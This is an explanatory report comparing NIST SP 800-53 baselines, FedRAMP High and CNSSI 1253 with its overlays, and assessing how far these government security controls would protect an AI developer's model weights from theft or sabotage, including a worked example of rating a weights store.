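# DoD Impact Level 6, FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253: what they require and how far they fit AI infrastructure

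## Controls, baselines and overlays: the background

The US government protects its sensitive cloud systems with three linked sets of security requirements: FedRAMP High for unclassified civilian data, CNSSI 1253 for national security systems, and the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 for information classified up to Secret. Officials wrote all three for government data. A newer question is whether a private AI developer could adopt them to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service, and how much it would gain by doing so.

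Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well, so they hold most of what a developer pays for in training. They are stored as an ordinary but very large file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the limits the developer places on its customers. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

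Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that models able to automate AI research would have huge economic potential and geopolitical consequences, giving states a strong incentive to acquire them or to stop rivals from doing so. Their draft, written by a non-profit task force, is the main attempt so far to turn the US government's requirements into a standard for AI developers. They plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6.

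### The catalogue

All three sets of requirements draw on one catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53. It is published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Federal agencies and contractors that run systems on their behalf must use the catalogue. NIST only encourages other private companies to use it, so an AI developer guarding its own weights on its own machines has no general duty to follow it but may do so voluntarily.

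Each entry in the catalogue is a control, a numbered statement of something that an organization or its systems must do. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, PS for personnel security, PE for physical and environmental protection and SR for supply chain risk management. The controls cover locks, staff screening and purchasing as well as firewalls and encryption.

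NIST's example is AU-4, which covers storage for audit records (the logs of who did what on a system). The base control requires an organization to set aside enough storage for the records it must keep. A control enhancement, AU-4(1), also requires it to move the records at a regular interval to a system other than the one being audited. An enhancement adds function or strength to its base control, and an organization that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. The numbers reflect the order in which NIST added items to the catalogue, not a ranking.

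The interval in AU-4(1) is a parameter, a blank that the organization fills in. NIST calls these blanks assignments if they accept any value and selections if they come with a list of options. Once filled in, the value becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the organization against the completed text. So a company that moves its logs every hour and one that moves them every month can both comply with AU-4(1).

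NIST warns of this for inherited controls, which are protections that one party operates and another relies on, as when a company rents space in someone else's guarded data center. Matching control numbers don't guarantee that the tenant has the protection it needs, so it has to check the parameters.

The current edition of the catalogue, Revision 5, dates from September 2020. NIST added one control and two enhancements in a minor release in August 2025 but left the baselines unchanged (NIST, 2025).

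### One control taken apart

The scope of the enhancement AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, depends on how an organization fills in a blank. The base control, AC-3, requires the organization's systems to enforce the access permissions it has approved. AC-3(2) adds "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank where the organization lists privileged commands or other actions. Two authorized people must approve any listed action before the system will carry it out.

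NIST offers the measure as a defense against insiders. Because two insiders can conspire, organizations should consider rotating the duty among staff. They should also consider what happens when public safety depends on an immediate response and the second person is unavailable.

If copying model weights out of storage needs two approvals, one bribed employee cannot do it alone through the normal route, and neither can an outsider who has stolen one employee's credentials. A company gets this protection from AC-3(2) only if it fills in the blank with an action that covers the copying, such as "export of model weights". A company that writes only "creation of administrator accounts" also fully meets AC-3(2), but a single administrator may still be able to copy the weights out.

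Thiergart and colleagues also leave the blank open. Organizations are to draw up their own lists, with emphasis on operations that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys guarding them. But at least one person from the draft's most heavily vetted group must take part in any dual authorization for weights. They also want technical enforcement rather than a written policy alone, either through cryptography that splits a secret between several people or through software that holds an operation until several people have approved it.

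### Three objectives and three ratings

Nobody applies the whole catalogue, so a federal agency has to decide how much of it a system needs. It first rates the harm a security failure would cause. The rating method comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, which takes three security objectives from federal law.

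Confidentiality means keeping information from people not authorized to see it. Integrity means guarding it against improper change or destruction, and availability means that the people who need it can reach it in time. For an AI developer, theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality, sabotage that alters them is a loss of integrity, and sabotage that shuts down the training cluster is a loss of availability.

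For each objective, the agency chooses one of three ratings based on the harm a loss could cause. NIST illustrates the ratings with the following kinds of harm, any one of which can be enough to justify a rating.

| Rating | Adverse effect | The organization's work | Assets and money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
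| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more primary functions stop | Major damage or loss | Severe harm, including death or life-threatening injury |

A system usually holds several kinds of information, and for each objective it takes the highest rating among them, a rule called the "high water mark". In one of NIST's examples, the control system of a power plant that supplies a large military installation holds live sensor data and some routine administrative files. Disclosing the sensor data would harm nobody, so confidentiality does not apply to it, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so it rates high for both integrity and availability. The administrative files rate low on all three objectives.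 The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could learn something useful from the system's own internal data.

Model weights fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Theft of a copy may not interrupt the developer's work at all, so testing whether the organization can still function understates the harm. A high rating has to be based on the financial loss or on the harm the thief could do to other people with the model. NIST wants agencies to consider the overall national interest when they apply the definitions, which makes a high rating easy to defend.

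The scale has no level above "high", which the power plant has already reached. A rating measures the damage a loss would do but not the skill of whoever might cause it, so NIST tells agencies to combine the ratings with separate information about threats and vulnerabilities.

### From ratings to a baseline

NIST's companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B), turns the ratings into a list of controls. The high water mark applies again at this step, so a system with even one high rating among its three counts as a high-impact system. The reasoning is that a breach of one objective usually affects the others. The agency then starts from the matching low, moderate or high baseline.

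The higher baselines contain more enhancements. Account management, AC-2, is in all three baselines. Automated account management, AC-2(1), is added at moderate, and monitoring accounts for unusual use, AC-2(12), is added at high. Dual authorization, AC-3(2), is in none of them, so a company could implement the full high baseline without requiring a second person's approval before someone copies its model weights.

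NIST lists several conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats, classified information and "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, well-funded attackers who break into a network and stay there). An organization to which any of these conditions applies is likely to need further controls from the catalogue. A company whose model weights interest a foreign intelligence service faces such attackers and probably recruited insiders too. By NIST's own account, even the high baseline is insufficient for that company, although some of its controls would hinder both.

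NIST expects organizations to adjust a baseline to fit their system, a step it calls tailoring. They fill in the parameters, add controls for particular threats, and drop or replace controls that do not suit the system. They must account for every control in the baseline, and a responsible official has to approve the reasons for each omission.

Tailoring could matter a good deal to an AI developer that fears theft more than downtime. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements that serve only availability and ten that serve only confidentiality. Most controls serve more than one objective and are on neither list. If the developer's system counts as high-impact solely because of the harm disclosure would cause, the developer may reduce the availability-only items to a lower baseline, provided that a risk assessment supports the change and the system's own security data stay as well protected as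 before. It could put the freed resources into measures against theft, such as AC-3(2).

### Overlays

Tailoring deals with one organization or system at a time. When many systems share a need that the baselines do not meet, someone can tailor the controls once for all of them and publish the result as an overlay. An overlay can add, remove or modify controls, set parameter values, and explain how a control applies to an unfamiliar technology. NIST cites its own overlay for industrial control systems as an example, and suggests insider threats and advanced persistent threats as subjects for others. Most overlays refine a baseline, but some are independent of any baseline, typically for a very specific purpose such as protecting classified information.

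The SL5 draft is an overlay of this kind for AI. Thiergart and colleagues chose the form partly because organizations that already use SP 800-53 could adopt it easily, and partly because it shows only what is new or different. The current version is partial, covering measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and leaving most of the established controls to later versions. A company that implemented only this draft would have large gaps.

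### Who writes what

Four bodies share the work. NIST writes the catalogue of controls, the rating method and the ordinary federal baselines. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government-wide scheme for assessing, authorizing and monitoring commercial cloud services. It has its own baselines for those services, and federal agencies must use it when they move systems to a commercial cloud.

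The Committee on National Security Systems sets the rules for national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. NIST's rating standard and baselines do not bind these systems. The committee's instruction, CNSSI 1253, has its own rating rules and baselines but takes its controls from NIST's catalogue.

The fourth body is the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), part of the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War. DISA writes the guides that govern the department's use of cloud services, chiefly the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Under an arrangement called FedRAMP+, the department accepts the results of a FedRAMP assessment, then adds more controls and sets stricter or more specific parameter values.

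For a cloud service that holds Secret information, the layers stack in this order:

1. SP 800-53: the catalogue of controls, with the blanks open
2. A FedRAMP baseline: a selection of those controls for cloud services, with many blanks filled in
3. FedRAMP+: the Defense Department's additional controls and values
4. CNSSI 1253 and its Classified Information Overlay: what national security systems and classified data need beyond that

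The term "impact level" has two meanings. NIST uses it for a system's rating of low, moderate or high. The Defense Department's Impact Levels, capitalized and numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, are classes of cloud service that depend on both the sensitivity of the data and the harm from losing it. DISA calls it inaccurate to attach those numbers to a FedRAMP baseline. Impact Level 6 is for information up to Secret and builds on high ratings for confidentiality and integrity. DISA's guide does not cover information above Secret.

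## FedRAMP High

FedRAMP High is the baseline a commercial cloud service must meet before federal agencies can use it for their most sensitive unclassified data. Typical users are law enforcement, tax, health and critical infrastructure systems, according to Schellman's *FedRAMP Baselines Explained* (2026), a guide from a firm that assesses services for the program. A breach of such a system could cause severe or catastrophic harm, the top rating on NIST's scale. In June 2026 FedRAMP renamed the level Class D.

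Under NIST's high water mark, a single high rating requires the full High baseline. A service that dispatches ambulances may hold few secrets but needs the baseline for availability, because an outage could kill people. A database of police informants needs the same baseline for confidentiality. An AI developer choosing where to store weights therefore learns little about protection against theft from the label alone, and would have to read how the provider implements particular controls. Under the current rules, components of a service can have different security categories if they handle different kinds of information (FedRAMP, 2026).

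### How many controls

The High baseline has 410 controls, including enhancements, under Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue. FedRAMP released its Revision 5 baselines on May 30, 2023, and its *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023) lists 410 controls for High, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. ATO Pathways' *FedRAMP Rev 5 High Baseline* also records 410 entries in FedRAMP's machine-readable file for High.

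Some sources still give the number of controls as 421, which is the Revision 4 figure. According to RISCPoint (2023), FedRAMP removed 60 controls from that High baseline and added 49, which leaves 410 in Revision 5. The lower count does not mean that the baseline became weaker, because NIST had folded several of the missing controls into others, as Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained* points out. The Art of Service's *FedRAMP Rev 5* gives a third figure, 417, without explanation. It matches neither revision and is probably a mistake.

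The list that FedRAMP published for Class D in June 2026 adds a fourth number, 409 controls. That is one fewer than before because the list omits CA-5, which required a written plan for fixing known weaknesses.

*NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* at myctrl.tools lists 370 controls in NIST's own high baseline. FedRAMP kept all of them and added 40. It chose its controls by scoring how well each one prevents, detects or responds to the methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

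Several of the 40 additions are directly relevant to the theft of a large file. SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, requires the provider to stop information from leaving without permission and to test periodically whether information can still get out. SI-4(18) requires it to analyze outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration. IR-4(6) extends incident handling to insider threats, and CA-8(2) adds red-team exercises. NIST's high baseline contains none of these four, so FedRAMP High is a better starting list for a developer worried about theft of its weights. However, both lists lack AC-3(2), Dual Authorization.

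### What High adds to Moderate

FedRAMP High has 87 more controls than Moderate. The difference is small in access control, where FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* marks seven of the family's 50 controls as required only at High. FedRAMP had set parameter values for four of those seven, but has since withdrawn three of the values.

| Control | What it requires | FedRAMP's older value | Value under the 2026 rules |
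|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4(4) | Encrypted traffic must not bypass the listed checks | Intrusion detection mechanisms | Provider decides |
| AC-6(3) | Staff may run the listed commands over a network only for a compelling, documented need | All privileged commands | Provider decides |
| AC-6(8) | The listed software must not run with more privileges than its user has | All software except documented exceptions | Unchanged |
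| AC-10 | Each account has a maximum number of simultaneous sessions | Three for privileged access, two for other access | Provider decides |

The other three cover the conditions for using an account (certain hours, for example), who may configure wireless networking, and how far wireless signals reach beyond the building.

For the other families, NIST's levels are a reasonable but inexact guide to what High adds. FedRAMP moved at least one of NIST's high-only controls, monitoring accounts for unusual use, into Moderate.

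NIST reserves the logging controls AU-5(2) and AU-6(6) for its high baseline. AU-5(2) requires an immediate alert to named staff when logging fails in specified ways, which matters because an intruder may try to turn logging off first. AU-6(6) requires the organization to compare its logs with its records of physical access. This comparison would expose an administrator login at a console inside the data center on a day when the door system has no record of that person's arrival.

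SC-7(21), a boundary protection control, requires the organization to isolate chosen components from the rest of the system. An AI developer could choose the servers that store its model weights.

Encryption requirements differ less between the levels than one might expect. SC-13, the general control on cryptography, appears in NIST's low, moderate and high baselines. FedRAMP has a separate policy on choosing cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. NIST runs a validation program in which accredited laboratories test these modules. High adds SC-12(1), which requires information to remain available after users lose their keys. Organizations often meet this requirement by keeping spare keys in escrow. The benefit for model weights is mixed, because the spare keys can also be stolen.

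The levels differ more sharply on incident response. In spring 2026 FedRAMP proposed that Class D providers report incidents within 15 minutes to one hour, depending on severity, according to Mondaq's *Leveling Up*. Providers at Class C, the successor to Moderate, would have between one hour and one business day. NIST's high baseline also requires, under IR-4(11), an integrated response team that the organization can send to any location it has identified.

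Every baseline requires control over who enters the facility. The High baseline also requires separate control over physical access to the system itself (PE-3(1)) and monitoring of the space that houses it (PE-6(4)). A technician with a badge for the front door would need further permission to reach the racks.

Much of the rest protects against interruptions in service. NIST reserves 83 controls for its high baseline. Twelve of them, more than from any other family, cover contingency planning, such as alternate processing sites, backup telephone and data lines, and restoration within a set time. Others deal with sprinklers, emergency power and water leaks. An air traffic system needs all of these protections, but for a developer mainly worried about someone stealing a copy of its model, a good part of the extra work would address other risks.

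### Fixed values and open blanks

Until 2026, FedRAMP set most parameters itself, and the older High baseline was quite specific about managing accounts. A provider had to disable an account within one hour of discovering that its holder posed a significant risk. It had to tell account managers within eight hours when someone left or changed jobs, and disable a user's account after 35 days without activity. It also had to review privileged accounts monthly.

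The current text leaves all of those blanks open. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that the program was removing the vast majority of its assigned values and nearly all of its additional control guidance. New applicants must follow the change from January 2027, and existing services must follow it from their first independent assessment after that date.

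FedRAMP gave two reasons. First, the values mostly came from older standards that the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security had agreed on before adopting commercial cloud services, and these values pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products. Second, providers promised only what the values required. If FedRAMP required something every 30 days, providers promised it every 30 days, even where their commercial product already did it daily. FedRAMP offers no figures for this, but providers have an incentive to do it, because writing down a stricter number gives an assessor more to fail them on.

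The drawback is that the baseline no longer guarantees much about frequency or scope. Each provider states its own values, and the agency has to judge whether they are good enough. One service may take an hour to shut out a suspected insider, while another with the same certification takes a week. A private developer that adopts the 2026 list for its own systems would also have to set the values itself, with no agency to object if they are lax. The older workbook is more useful for that purpose, even though FedRAMP (2026) files it under "legacy" and warns readers to take care in citing it.

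### How a service gets through

The established route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5 after the edition of the control catalogue, starts when a federal agency that wants the service agrees to sponsor it. The provider then writes a system security plan, which traditionally describes the service, defines its authorization boundary (the line around the people, equipment and software under assessment), maps how data crosses that boundary, and explains how the provider implements each control. A companion workbook lists which duties belong to the provider and which to the customer.

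Problems in security plans often involve the boundary. In 2023, FedRAMP added detailed instructions for the boundary, network and data flow diagrams to its templates because reviewers kept finding problems in those diagrams. It also began asking providers to list every outside service they rely on that lacks FedRAMP authorization, and every place where the system uses encryption.

Next the provider hires an accredited outside assessor, known for most of the program's life as a third-party assessment organization (3PAO). The assessor writes a test plan, checks the controls and reports every weakness it finds, including those the provider fixed during testing. The provider remains responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, and under the 2026 rules it must submit the application itself. FedRAMP used to let assessors submit it, which left it unclear who was responsible for the contents.

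The assessment includes penetration testing, in which testers independent of the provider try to break in under rules both sides have agreed on beforehand. The older baseline required this at least once a year. The attack exercises under CA-8(2) go further and may include tricking staff as well as attacking software. This is closer to how an intelligence service would approach a company with valuable model weights, though how close depends on how the organization defines the exercise.

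An authorizing official, who must be a federal employee, then reads the evidence and either accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf or refuses. To accept it, the official signs an authorization to operate, which the agency sends to FedRAMP. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision. FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" to distinguish it from an agency's authorization, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains.

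A service can be fully authorized with known weaknesses if the authorizing official has seen them and judged the risk acceptable. Unfixed weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists each one with a schedule for fixing it. Under the older rules, the provider had to update and submit this plan at least monthly.

After authorization, continuous monitoring lasts for as long as agencies use the service. The older High baseline required scans of operating systems, databases, web applications, containers and configurations at least monthly, and the independent assessor had to run its own scans at least yearly. To apply at Class D, a provider must now submit a package it has checked within the past seven days, with an independent assessment no more than three months old. An assessor can refresh an older assessment, up to a limit of nine months, by reviewing what has changed.

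### FedRAMP 20x

A provider without a sponsor could once seek authorization from the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The board could authorize services for government-wide use and oversee their monitoring. It also approved the Revision 5 baselines. The board no longer exists, and FedRAMP describes its process as historical. Many entries in the older control workbook still require approval from "JAB/AO", meaning the board or an agency's authorizing official.

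FedRAMP 20x, which opened to all providers in summer 2026, is the replacement for the whole Rev5 process. FedRAMP certifies a service directly, with no agency sponsor. Providers no longer write a paragraph on each control in a security plan. They report against Key Security Indicators, which measure security outcomes, and supply much of the evidence as machine-readable data. Automated evidence can show whether firewall rules are in force this week, while a written claim that staff review them may be out of date. The value of automated evidence still depends on the choice of what to measure.

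Services still on Rev5 must make similar changes. A Certification Package Overview replaces most of the system security plan. A Security Decision Record contains the control-by-control part and the assessor's findings, and a Secure Configuration Guide describes what customers must do themselves.

AI companies are among the early users of FedRAMP 20x. On November 3, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification under 20x. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification at the same level, and an Anthropic product was among nearly 100 in the queue. All of these are below High, and Will found no 20x certification at Class D.

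No 20x route to High is open yet. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned a Class D pilot for late 2026 and regular certification for early 2027. It has since postponed the pilot to January 2027 and extended this phase of work to at least June, according to a November 29 update in Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026).

FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposes a pilot of at most ten services. FedRAMP expects few commercial services to invest in the full level of assurance. After the pilot, a provider would first have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action. New indicators would cover foreign ownership, control or influence over the provider. FedRAMP expects Class D to give more assurance than High does under Rev5.

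FedRAMP designed 20x for services that run on someone else's certified cloud. It has not yet written rules for companies that operate their own physical infrastructure, but plans to add them in 2027. An AI developer therefore cannot currently use 20x, at any class, for a service hosted in its own data centers.

A new applicant at High currently needs to use Rev5 and have a sponsoring agency. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, so if the Class D pilot is delayed again, there may be a period when new applicants can't apply at High. Existing Rev5 certifications should last somewhat longer. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports a planned end date of December 31, 2028.

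A developer that only wants to protect its own weights has no agency customer and no cloud service to sell to agencies, so neither route is meant for it. It can still adopt the control list and hire an assessor privately, but it would get no certification, and no federal official would review the risks it had accepted.

### Where High stops

FedRAMP High is for unclassified information only. Descriptions of the baseline can obscure this. Schellman, for example, lists "national security applications" among its common uses. Some unclassified work related to national security belongs under FedRAMP High, but legally defined national security systems, including any that handle classified information, fall under the Committee on National Security Systems instead.

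A High certification does not permit a provider to store any Secret documents. The baseline treats the arrival of one as a spill. FedRAMP's additions to NIST's list include IR-9, Information Spillage Response, and three of its enhancements. These cover what to do when information reaches a system that is not authorized to hold it, including training staff for spills, keeping people working during the cleanup, and dealing with anyone who saw information they were not authorized to see.

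## CNSSI 1253: security requirements for national security systems

Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines national security systems to include those for intelligence, military command, weapons, classified information, and codes and codebreaking related to national security. The definition also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, except routine ones such as payroll.

The definition covers only systems used or run by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf. An AI developer's own store of weights is therefore not a national security system, however valuable the weights are. A system the developer runs for an intelligence agency could be one, and the company's contract would then impose the requirements. For example, DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) told defense organizations to rate their information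 under CNSSI 1253 when deciding which controls to put in a request for proposals.

CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), is the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) instruction for rating these systems and choosing their controls. The committee sets separate requirements because national security systems face different threats, owing to their missions, where they operate and who has access to them. Agencies otherwise follow NIST's general process, but CNSSI 1253 takes precedence where the two conflict on a national security system.

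### The edition in force

The current edition, dated July 29, 2022, follows Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue. It replaced CNSS's *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), which followed Revision 4. The SL5 draft still cites the 2014 text, and a policy chart from CSIAC, a Defense Department information center, still listed the instruction under its 2014 title in November 2025.

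The most visible change is the layout. In 2014, CNSS put all its control selections in a single Table D-1 and the parameter values in a separate appendix. The 2022 edition has 20 tables, D-1 to D-20, one for each family of controls, and each table includes the parameter values. Table D-1 now covers only access control, so a reader who follows an old reference to it will miss the other 19 families.

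Supply chain security changed more in substance. NIST created a separate family of controls for it in Revision 5, and CNSS added several of them to its baselines. One is SR-4, which requires an organization to record where its systems and components came from and who has handled them. These controls matter to an AI developer because it buys most of its chips and networking equipment from other companies. A developer working from the 2014 edition would miss the new family.

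CNSS also added a privacy baseline for every national security system. An agency that omits a baseline control without a substitute must now record the gap and its risks in the plan of action and milestones. In 2014, the authorizing official could decide whether to list the gap there.

For moderate and high ratings, the 2014 edition required agencies to count only harm "exceeding mission expectations", because military missions often involve some expected losses. CNSS has since dropped the phrase. It would have made little difference to model weights, because losing them is not an expected part of any developer's operations.

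### Three separate ratings

FedRAMP has a single High baseline for any service with at least one high rating. CNSS, however, keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate throughout control selection. It writes them as three letters in that order, so M-M-H means moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity and high availability. Each of the three objectives has three possible ratings, which makes 27 possible categorizations.

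The owner of each kind of information on a system sets that information's ratings, even if someone else runs the system. For each objective, the system takes the highest of these ratings, as under NIST's method. Managers may not change a rating to get stricter or cheaper controls. They must instead adjust the controls later, during tailoring, and give reasons.

The tables then work as a lookup. Every control has nine cells, for low, moderate and high under each of the three objectives. An "X" means that NIST's own baselines include the control, and a "+" means that CNSS added it. A blank means that the rating does not call for it. These five rows show how much the pattern varies:

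| Control | Confidentiality (L / M / H) | Integrity (L / M / H) | Availability (L / M / H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for unusual use | + / + / X | + / + / X | blank |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | + / + / + | blank | blank |
| SI-7(9), verifying the boot process | blank | + / + / + | blank |
| PE-11, emergency power | blank | blank | blank / X / X |
| AU-5(2), immediate alerts when logging fails | blank | blank | blank / blank / X |

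An agency reads down one column for each objective and combines the results. For a system rated c for confidentiality, i for integrity and a for availability, the baseline is

B(c, i, a) = C(c) ∪ I(i) ∪ A(a),

where C(c) is the set of controls with a mark in the confidentiality column for rating c, and I(i) and A(a) are the corresponding sets for the other two objectives. The symbol ∪ means that the agency takes every control that appears in at least one of the sets. A system rated H-L-L therefore needs SC-7(10) but not emergency power, while one rated L-L-H needs both, because SC-7(10) applies even at low confidentiality.

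### What the baselines assume

CNSS assumes that insider threats exist in the organizations that run national security systems, and that advanced persistent threats are targeting these systems and may already be inside them. NIST's baselines do not address either threat. Because developers of valuable models face both, CNSSI 1253 fits them more closely than NIST's high baseline does.

CNSS describes the controls based on these assumptions as the minimum that an organization should provide, and does not claim that they fully address either threat. It expects agencies to add controls where their own risk assessments show a need.

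The other assumptions are more ordinary, and CNSS takes most of them from NIST. It assumes that systems have several users, some of whom are not allowed to see all the information, and that data stays on the system for a while. It also assumes that the organization has the people and money to implement the controls, and that systems are networked and "general purpose in nature". A large training cluster does not fit the "general purpose" description well, because it is built from specialized chips for one kind of work. If a system departs from an assumption, the agency has to adjust the controls to compensate.

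### The added controls

CNSS gives a reason for each "+", most often insider threats, advanced persistent threats or what it calls "NSS best practice". Many of the additions apply a control at lower ratings than NIST does. For example, NIST requires monitoring accounts for unusual use only in its high baseline, but CNSS requires it on every national security system because an insider can also do damage from a system with low ratings.

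Other additions appear in none of NIST's baselines. Two of these, SC-7(10) on exfiltration and IR-4(6) on insider threats, are also in FedRAMP High. CNSS also requires organizations to hunt continuously for intruders who have got past their defenses (RA-10). Under SI-7(9), they must check that a machine's startup software is intact, since an attacker who controls startup can hide from security tools that load later.

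Two additions would be awkward for many AI developers. PS-3(4) requires people with access to certain information to meet citizenship requirements. CNSS does not specify those requirements, so an organization could write a fairly loose rule, but a strict one would exclude many researchers at AI companies. SA-9(8) requires outside providers to process and store data within US jurisdiction. A developer that rents data centers abroad could not use them for a system under this control.

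Some additions apply only if at least one of the three ratings is high. One is CA-8(3), which requires testers to try to get past a facility's physical defenses. Another 32 are enhancements to SA-8 that turn general design principles, such as secure defaults and reduced complexity, into requirements. These 32 make the list much longer but probably not much stricter, because an assessor will find it harder to judge whether a system is simple enough than whether its alarm works.

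CNSS also occasionally removes a requirement. For example, IA-12(5), which requires confirming a person's address as part of an identity check, is in NIST's moderate and high baselines but not in any baseline for national security systems.

CNSS fills in many of the parameters with minimum values, and agencies may set stricter ones. On account management, these are not always stricter than the values FedRAMP used for its High baseline until 2026:

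| Action | Older FedRAMP High value | CNSSI 1253 value |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the account of someone who poses a significant risk | Within one hour | Within 30 minutes |
| Tell account managers that someone has left or changed jobs | Within eight hours | Within 24 hours |
| Disable an unused account | After 35 days | After 90 days |
| Review accounts | Monthly for privileged accounts | At least quarterly |

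CNSSI 1253 requires faster action against a suspected insider but is less strict about routine tasks. It also leaves some important parameters undefined, including how often organizations must test their defenses against exfiltration under SC-7(10).

### A worked example: a store of model weights

This example is only an illustration, because a private company's weights are not a national security system by default. Suppose a developer keeps the finished weights of its strongest model in a dedicated store and decides to rate the store by CNSS's method.

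Confidentiality rates high because a thief with a copy of the weights could use the model to do severe harm. Integrity also rates high because someone who altered the weights could change how the model behaves for everyone who relies on it. Availability can reasonably rate low if customers use copies that run elsewhere and the developer has a backup, since an outage of the store would then be an inconvenience. These ratings make the store's categorization H-H-L. The systems that serve customers would need a separate and probably higher availability rating.

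Under the high-water mark, the two high ratings would impose all 370 controls in NIST's high baseline, including those that serve only availability. The developer could then argue for removing some of those through tailoring, whereas CNSSI 1253 leaves them out of the baseline from the start.

A count of the tables shows that the low availability rating removes just under 40 of NIST's 370 controls. Of these, 27 concern contingency planning, and most of the others concern the building:

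- an alternate storage site (CP-6), an alternate processing site (CP-7) and backup telecommunications (CP-8), with all the enhancements to them that NIST's high baseline includes
- protection for power equipment and cabling (PE-9), emergency shutoff (PE-10) and emergency power (PE-11)
- maintenance and spare parts within a set time (MA-6)

The store would still need a contingency plan, training and tests for that plan, and encrypted backups. Dropping the alternate sites may even improve security, because each additional site that holds the weights is another place where someone could steal them. The store would also no longer need to meet SC-12(1), which is a common reason for keeping spare encryption keys that a thief could take.

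Two of the omissions, AU-5(2) and PE-18, look like mistakes for this store, and a careful developer would put both back during tailoring. AU-5(2) requires an immediate alert when logging fails. CNSS ties it to availability alone, but it also helps to catch a thief who turns logging off. PE-18 covers where equipment stands within a building. It is meant partly to limit damage from hazards such as flooding and partly to reduce opportunities for unauthorized access.

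The additions far outnumber the omissions. By the same count, the H-H-L baseline includes about 200 controls and enhancements that are not in NIST's high baseline, for a total of around 530. Keeping the ratings separate lets the developer do without some generators and backup sites, but the assumption that capable attackers and insiders are present adds much more work than this saves.

Even this longer list omits AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, from every baseline. For systems rated high for integrity, CNSS does require two people to approve certain actions on audit records, under AU-9(5). An administrator could therefore need a second person's approval to delete logs but not to copy model weights. The baselines also lack SI-4(18) (analyzing outgoing traffic for covert exfiltration) and CA-8(2) (red-team exercises). FedRAMP High includes both of these, so a developer who wants the strongest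 controls from each list has to combine them.

### Overlays

After choosing a baseline, an agency tailors it. In the 2022 edition, the first step in tailoring is to apply any relevant overlays. Each overlay has questions that determine whether it applies to a system. Besides the one for classified information, CNSS names overlays for privacy, cross-domain solutions (equipment that passes data between networks of different classification), intelligence and space platforms.

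Several overlays may apply to one system, and they can conflict. For example, an overlay for isolated networks might remove a control on outside connections while another overlay adds it. CNSS has no automatic rule for resolving conflicts, such as letting the stricter overlay win. The authorizing official and the agency's senior privacy official decide together, after consulting the information owner, the system owner, and the people responsible for risk across the organization. Under the 2014 version of CNSSI 1253, the authorizing official decided without the privacy official.

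This leaves a good deal to judgment, as does the rest of tailoring. An agency may remove a control, even one that an overlay added, if the risk it addresses does not exist and no law, regulation or policy requires it. If the risk does exist but the control won't work on the system, the agency can use a substitute. It may not remove a control because it lacks the money or staff. In that case the control still applies, and the agency has to document the shortfall so that senior officials can decide whether to accept the risk. At a private developer, only the company's own management would enforce this rule.

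### The Classified Information Overlay

CNSS's baselines do not address classified information, even at H-H-H, so an agency adds the Classified Information Overlay to cover it. The *Closed Isolated Network Overlay* dates this overlay to May 9, 2014, and cites it as Attachment 5 to Appendix F of the 2014 edition. Other documents use different names for it. In 2022, CNSS called it the "Classified NSS Overlay" and moved its overlays to Appendix E. *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, a list from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls it the "Classified Systems Overlay".

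NIST's catalogue contains a number of controls for classified systems. CNSS selects none of the following for any of its baselines, which leaves them to the overlay or to an agency's own tailoring:

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| PS-3(1) | Users hold a clearance for the most highly classified information they can reach on the system |
| PS-6(2) | Users of specially protected classified information need it for their official duties and have signed a nondisclosure agreement |
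| MA-5(2) | Maintenance staff hold clearances for everything on the system |
| MA-5(3) | Maintenance staff are US citizens |
| AC-19(4) | Nobody brings an unclassified mobile device into a facility with classified systems unless the authorizing official permits it |
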